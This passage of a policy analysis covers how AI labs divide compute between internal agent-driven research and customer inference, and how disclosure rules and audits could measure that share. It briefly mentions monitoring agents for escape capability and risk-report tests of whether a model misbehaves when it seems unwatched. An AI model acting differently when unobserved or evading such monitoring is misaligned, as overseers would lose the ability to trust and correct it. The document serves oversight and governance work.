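If the agents' share of other compute stays constant, internal use would overtake customer use in 2028 at a margin of 85%, and never at 70%. Assuming a constant share is probably too cautious, because the part of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the agents' share doubled over the year, internal use would overtake customer use in about 11 months at a margin of 85%, and in a little over five years at 70%.

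### Who pays, and who gets the chips

Labs pay for internal use mostly with money from customers. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) compares that burn with a compute bill of $856 billion. Even if the whole burn went on compute, revenue would have to cover the other $578 billion, or 68% of the bill. A lab that lost its customers would therefore soon have to cut its internal use too, so customers have some indirect power over AI they never see.

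Revenue from customers limits how much compute a lab can buy, but only loosely limits the share it can use internally. At a gross margin of 40%, a lab has 67 cents left for everything else for each dollar it spends serving customers. At 85%, it has $5.67. That money also has to cover salaries and other costs, but a lab with high margins can easily afford more internal use than customer use.

Limited chip supply is a similar case. The labs' compute can't grow faster than the world's forever. In the short run, Anthropic has had to pay considerably more for chips on short-term contracts. But supply may be loosening, since The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

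Internal use could overtake customer use without taking a very large share of a lab's chips. Suppose Anthropic's customers start with 30% of its compute and internal AI-driven R&D with 8.4%. If total compute grows fourfold a year, customer use threefold and internal use sixfold, the two uses meet after 1.8 years, when each has about 18% of the total. The rest is available for training and experiments.

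Those experiments compete with agents for chips. In Tadepalli's model, a lab that spends its research budget as efficiently as possible puts 55% into labour and 45% into R&D compute. If agents replaced all human researchers, they could take up to 55% of the budget, and after that their use would grow only as fast as the experiments. At the crossing in the last example, agents would have about 21% of the compute that doesn't serve customers. The 55% limit would therefore not prevent the crossing, but it would stop agents from taking nearly all of a lab's research compute.

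The limit could be lower in practice. In the model, if agents' work becomes half as expensive, the lab buys twice as much of it and spends the same. But if agents' ideas are of little use without experiments to test them, the lab will buy less than twice as much, and the agents' share of spending will fall as their work becomes cheaper.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that compute will keep growing until 2030. It lists tight regulation, a change in investors' mood, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of R&D among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

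Labs could also agree to slow down. Amodei called for this in September, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which the publication considers out of the question.

Governments could instead limit R&D compute, which Tadepalli thinks his result favours. If a limit froze Anthropic's R&D compute at its July level, agents kept using 12% of it, and customer use tripled in a year, E/I would rise from 3.6 to 10.8. But the lab could run fewer experiments and more agents. If the agents' share rose from 12% to 36%, internal use would triple too, and E/I would stay at 3.6.

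## Disclosure rules that would make the share measurable

An outsider needs to know how a lab divides its chips to limit its R&D compute or check whether internal use is overtaking customer use. None of the main AI laws requires a lab to report this. Several require it to report how dangerous its internal use is, but not how much of it there is. The useful questions about each rule are what number it would produce, who would receive it and how often.

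### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of what it has found about "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

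A lab could comply by writing that its agents lack the skill to escape and are monitored, without saying how many chips they run on. The summaries are also confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public wouldn't learn the number even if a lab included it.

Under the revenue test, a lab that trained a frontier model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing wouldn't have to send any summaries unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue. Yet its outside share would be 100%. The summaries also needn't cover most classified use, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

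The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes. The act imposes nearly the same duty to send quarterly summaries, and also makes large developers file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the list of what the statement must identify includes the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not compute.

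But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the regulator has broad power to make rules, so it could probably ask for a compute split without a new law. This looks like the most direct way to get a figure anywhere in the United States. Developers would have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changed materially. The law specifically penalises false information in the statement. California's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and a lab's compliance with its own safety framework, so a false compute figure might not violate it.

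New York's fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for failing to send a required report is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal deployment?

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. The argument that it does starts with the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". A lab seems to meet that definition when it connects an unreleased model to its code and its computing cluster and lets staff rely on it.

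The Act applies to general-purpose models, as opposed to systems built on them, only when a provider places them on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that Recital 97 closes this gap because it treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This may be the weakest step in the argument, since recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own.

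A lab could also rely on two exceptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which a lab might say describes an agent that trains the next model. Kwon and Casper reply that Article 2(8) covers only work before any deployment, including internal deployment. They read Article 2(6) as meant for systems such as models built to study safety, and count speeding up a commercial model as product development. The word "sole" supports their reading, because the same agents often also fix product code. An American lab running its agents on American servers could still argue that nothing happened in the EU.

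Even if the Act does cover internal deployment, it wouldn't produce a figure for the share. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires "a description of how the model has been used", including in developing other models (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Companies send that description to the European AI Office in a report due when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that when a model is never released, the office mainly receives a high-level account of the company's safety procedures.

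### The United States and China

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have provided part of the data needed to measure the share. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The US government would have known the total computing power at each large site, but not how its users divided it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

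Congress has considered several replacements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights. It bans deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper see no way to enforce the bill against a lab that keeps its model in-house. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also lists transparency reports. None of these descriptions mentions a compute split.

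A federal law could reduce disclosure. If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws without requiring labs to report on internal use, labs could stop sending the quarterly summaries. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

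China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Chinese officials, unlike most governments, publish national token totals, but they don't separate out internal use.

| Rule | Status | What it produces on internal use | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Summary of risk | State emergency office | Every three months |
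| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Summary of risk | State financial regulator | Every three months |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, coverage disputed | Description of use | European AI Office | On market release and after material changes |
| US federal bills | Not on the House floor by mid-September 2026 | Audits and incident reports | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |
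| China | Rules for public services in force | National token total, with internal use not separated | The public | Irregularly |

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper say these laws are weak because they come from product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it. They identify three gaps.

Both state laws require a lab to review its safeguards before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to hours, tokens, the number of staff or how much the lab relies on the output.

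Compliance checks also assess a model at one point in time, while internal systems keep changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a lab assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the lab never had to report a change because it judged each step too small to matter.

The third gap is that regulators hear about an internal model only if the lab tells them, whereas customers, researchers and journalists all notice a released one. A power to request documents doesn't help much if the regulator doesn't know which documents exist. Staff could tell the regulator, but California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, and so knows how the lab divides its chips, may well not qualify.

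One of Kwon and Casper's possible remedies would help with measurement too. A regulator could define "extensively" by the total compute a lab has spent running a model internally. Suppose the limit were 10^26 operations, the same as the threshold for training. A model with a trillion weights needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so it would reach the limit after

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 50 trillion tokens.

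At the rate Google's internal developer tools used tokens in May 2026, reaching that limit would take about 17 days, or longer if many of the tokens were cached. The regulator would learn only that the lab had passed the limit, but the lab would have to count its tokens to know that it had. Kwon and Casper think such a limit would be harder to game than a definition based on what the model does, though it might not track risk very well.

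### What researchers want labs to disclose

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The only question about compute is what proportion of a lab's internal inference runs on "internally deployed models", averaged over the month before publication.

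The answer would not give the outside share, because the calculation leaves out customer use. It is also unclear which models count as internally deployed. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too, but elsewhere they contrast these models with public ones. Suppose 60% of a lab's internal inference runs on an unreleased model, 30% on a released model that researchers use, and 10% on a released model used only by the sales team. The answer is 90% under the definition, but 60% if only unreleased models count.

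Charnock and colleagues also pick out four questions that labs should answer first, because they are useful and carry little burden or risk, but the compute question isn't among them.

Delaney and colleagues come closer. Their guide organises a risk report around means, motive and opportunity: whether a model or an employee could do serious harm, would want to, and would get the chance. Under means, they suggest reporting how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. They also suggest comparing spending on inference for AI research with researchers' salaries.

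Outsiders could combine the salary comparison with company accounts to compare spending on internal research use and customer use. If a lab paid its researchers $1 billion and spent half as much on inference for research, that inference cost $500 million. If serving customers cost $2.5 billion, the lab spent five times as much on inference for customers as on inference for research.

| Proposed item | Proposed by | Measures | Use for the outside share |
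|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference on internally deployed models | Charnock and colleagues | Quantity | Divides internal use only |
| Inference for AI research against salaries | Delaney and colleagues | Quantity | Gives internal use in dollars if payroll is known |
| Compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments | Delaney and colleagues | Quantity | Shows what agents control, not how much they run |
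| Share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Charnock and colleagues | Oversight | None |
| Tests of whether a model misbehaves when it seems unwatched | Delaney and colleagues | Risk | None |
| Who has access to internal models | Both | Risk | None |

The guide's scope would still make a total hard to calculate. It covers only systems riskier than anything the developer has released, and a lab running several similar models can report on just the riskiest. These limits make sense for a risk report, but a lab whose staff ran trillions of tokens a day through an ordinary released model might not have to report anything beyond its basic obligations.

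### Investors have learned more than the public has from AI law

So far the best public figures on how labs divide their compute have come from documents written for investors. MiniMax and Z.ai published the figures behind their R&D and inference spending because they were selling shares in Hong Kong, and Anthropic disclosed its total compute bill in its prospectus. California may have received useful numbers confidentially, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

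Compute is one of a lab's largest costs, so investors want to know about it. Auditors check annual accounts, and a company that misleads investors can be sued. A listed company in the United States must also publish results every quarter, as often as SB 53 requires its summaries.

Company accounts are in dollars, and they usually combine the cost of agents that do research with the cost of the training runs those agents launch. They needn't record staff use of a released model separately from customer traffic. Google and Meta can report their AI labs' costs as part of much larger businesses, and a privately held lab may not publish accounts at all. A securities regulator could fix part of this by asking labs to divide the compute bill into customer inference, internal inference and everything else. It would have to argue that investors need the split, which is plausible because only customer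 inference brings in revenue directly.

### Checking the numbers

A lab's own figure might be wrong, so someone has to be able to check it. An evaluator working inside the lab could do this with fairly little work. Suppose METR drew 400 chip-hours at random from a lab's records for the quarter and asked engineers what each one was for. If 20% turned out to be internal agents, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Labs sometimes allow this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models. But METR needs the labs' consent, and Anthropic dropped the planned check of its compute split.

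Cloud companies' records are harder for a lab to control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the categories they report should add up to the total on their suppliers' invoices. If the invoices show a billion chip-hours and the report accounts for 800 million, the lab would have to explain the missing 200 million. Invoices don't show what the chips were used for, though, so a lab that counted its own agents' use as customer use would still match the total. Billing records would help catch that, because customers pay for most API tokens and auditors already check the revenue. Google has no such invoices because it uses its own chips.

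Chips could also record their own activity. A meter on each chip might distinguish training from generating text, because in large training runs thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, while generation mostly keeps a chip's memory busy. But a model does the same computation whether it is answering an engineer, answering a customer or producing a rollout for training. A meter could therefore check a lab's total inference, but not who it is for. Meters would also require the chipmakers' help, and labs would worry about who else could read them.

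### Objections from the labs

Labs have an interest in keeping their compute split secret. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosing it could reveal a new pre-training run to competitors well before the model's release. They propose publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. Kwon and Casper add that banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already let regulators check sensitive information. A simpler option is to publish the ratio of internal to customer inference, which leaves out training.

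If one lab reported publicly that its internal use had doubled, its rivals might rush to match it. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping such figures non-public where there is a danger of such a race. The regulator could instead publish one combined figure for all labs. With five labs, this would hide each lab's use, but with only two, each could subtract its own use and learn the other's.

It is harder to stop labs from gaming the categories. A lab that wanted to report a low outside share could call its agents' work "evaluation", or release a model to a few customers so that all staff use of it counts as use of a released product. The best defence is probably to classify each request by who sent it and whether anyone relied on the result, and to count a model as released only once customers use it substantially. Requiring labs to report both the narrow and the broad share would also help,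 because moving staff use between released and unreleased models changes only the narrow share.

Security is a weaker objection to disclosing a compute split than to other disclosures, because knowing that, say, 20% of a lab's inference is internal wouldn't help anyone steal a model. A description of how the lab monitors its staff could, which is why Delaney and colleagues want that material in a confidential annex.

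Nobody has published a good estimate of what disclosure would cost. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a lab lists its internal models and sets up its reporting. Labs would also have to label their workloads, but a lab that schedules jobs across hundreds of thousands of chips presumably labels many of those jobs already. Applying the rules only to large labs would spare small ones the burden, but size should be measured by compute use so that a large lab with no sales isn't exempt.

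### A quarterly template

A lab could report everything needed for both definitions on one page. The chip-hours below are invented.

| Line | Use of compute during the quarter | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inference for customers, including free users | 300 |
| B | Staff and agents using released models | 30 |
| C | Staff and agents using unreleased models | 70 |
| D | Rollouts, synthetic data and automated evaluation | 150 |
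| E | Other training and experiments | 400 |
| F | Idle or unclassified | 50 |
| | Total, matched to invoices or the lab's own chip records | 1,000 |

The two shares for this lab would be

narrow share = C ÷ (A + B + C) = 70 ÷ 400 = 17.5%,

broad share = (B + C + D) ÷ (A + B + C + D) = 250 ÷ 550 = 45%.

Line F needs a limit, because if all 50 million of its hours were really agents on an unreleased model, the narrow share would be 27%. The lab should convert the chip-hours into H100-equivalents and give tokens for lines A to D, with cached tokens separate. It should also say how much of lines B and C was AI-driven R&D, and how much of line E was started by agents themselves. The lab would report classified work in a separate return to an official with the right clearance, and a cloud company would file a matching return for models it runs for its own customers.

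The figures should cover the whole quarter, since a lab could plan its training runs around a single week or month. The regulator would get the full table within a few weeks, and the public would get the two shares three months later.

Neither this template nor any other reporting duty on labs could measure self-hosted use. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a hospital running a downloaded model has no duties under it. The model's developer also has no usage data to report. A government could require open-weight models to come with software that reports back, but users could remove it or run the weights with a different program. Requiring every user to report would mean collecting forms from millions of laptop owners to measure very little computing. A more practical rule would require only those who own or rent more than, say, 1,000 AI chips to report how many chip-hours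 they use to run open-weight models. That would measure the biggest self-hosters' use, but the rest would still have to be estimated.
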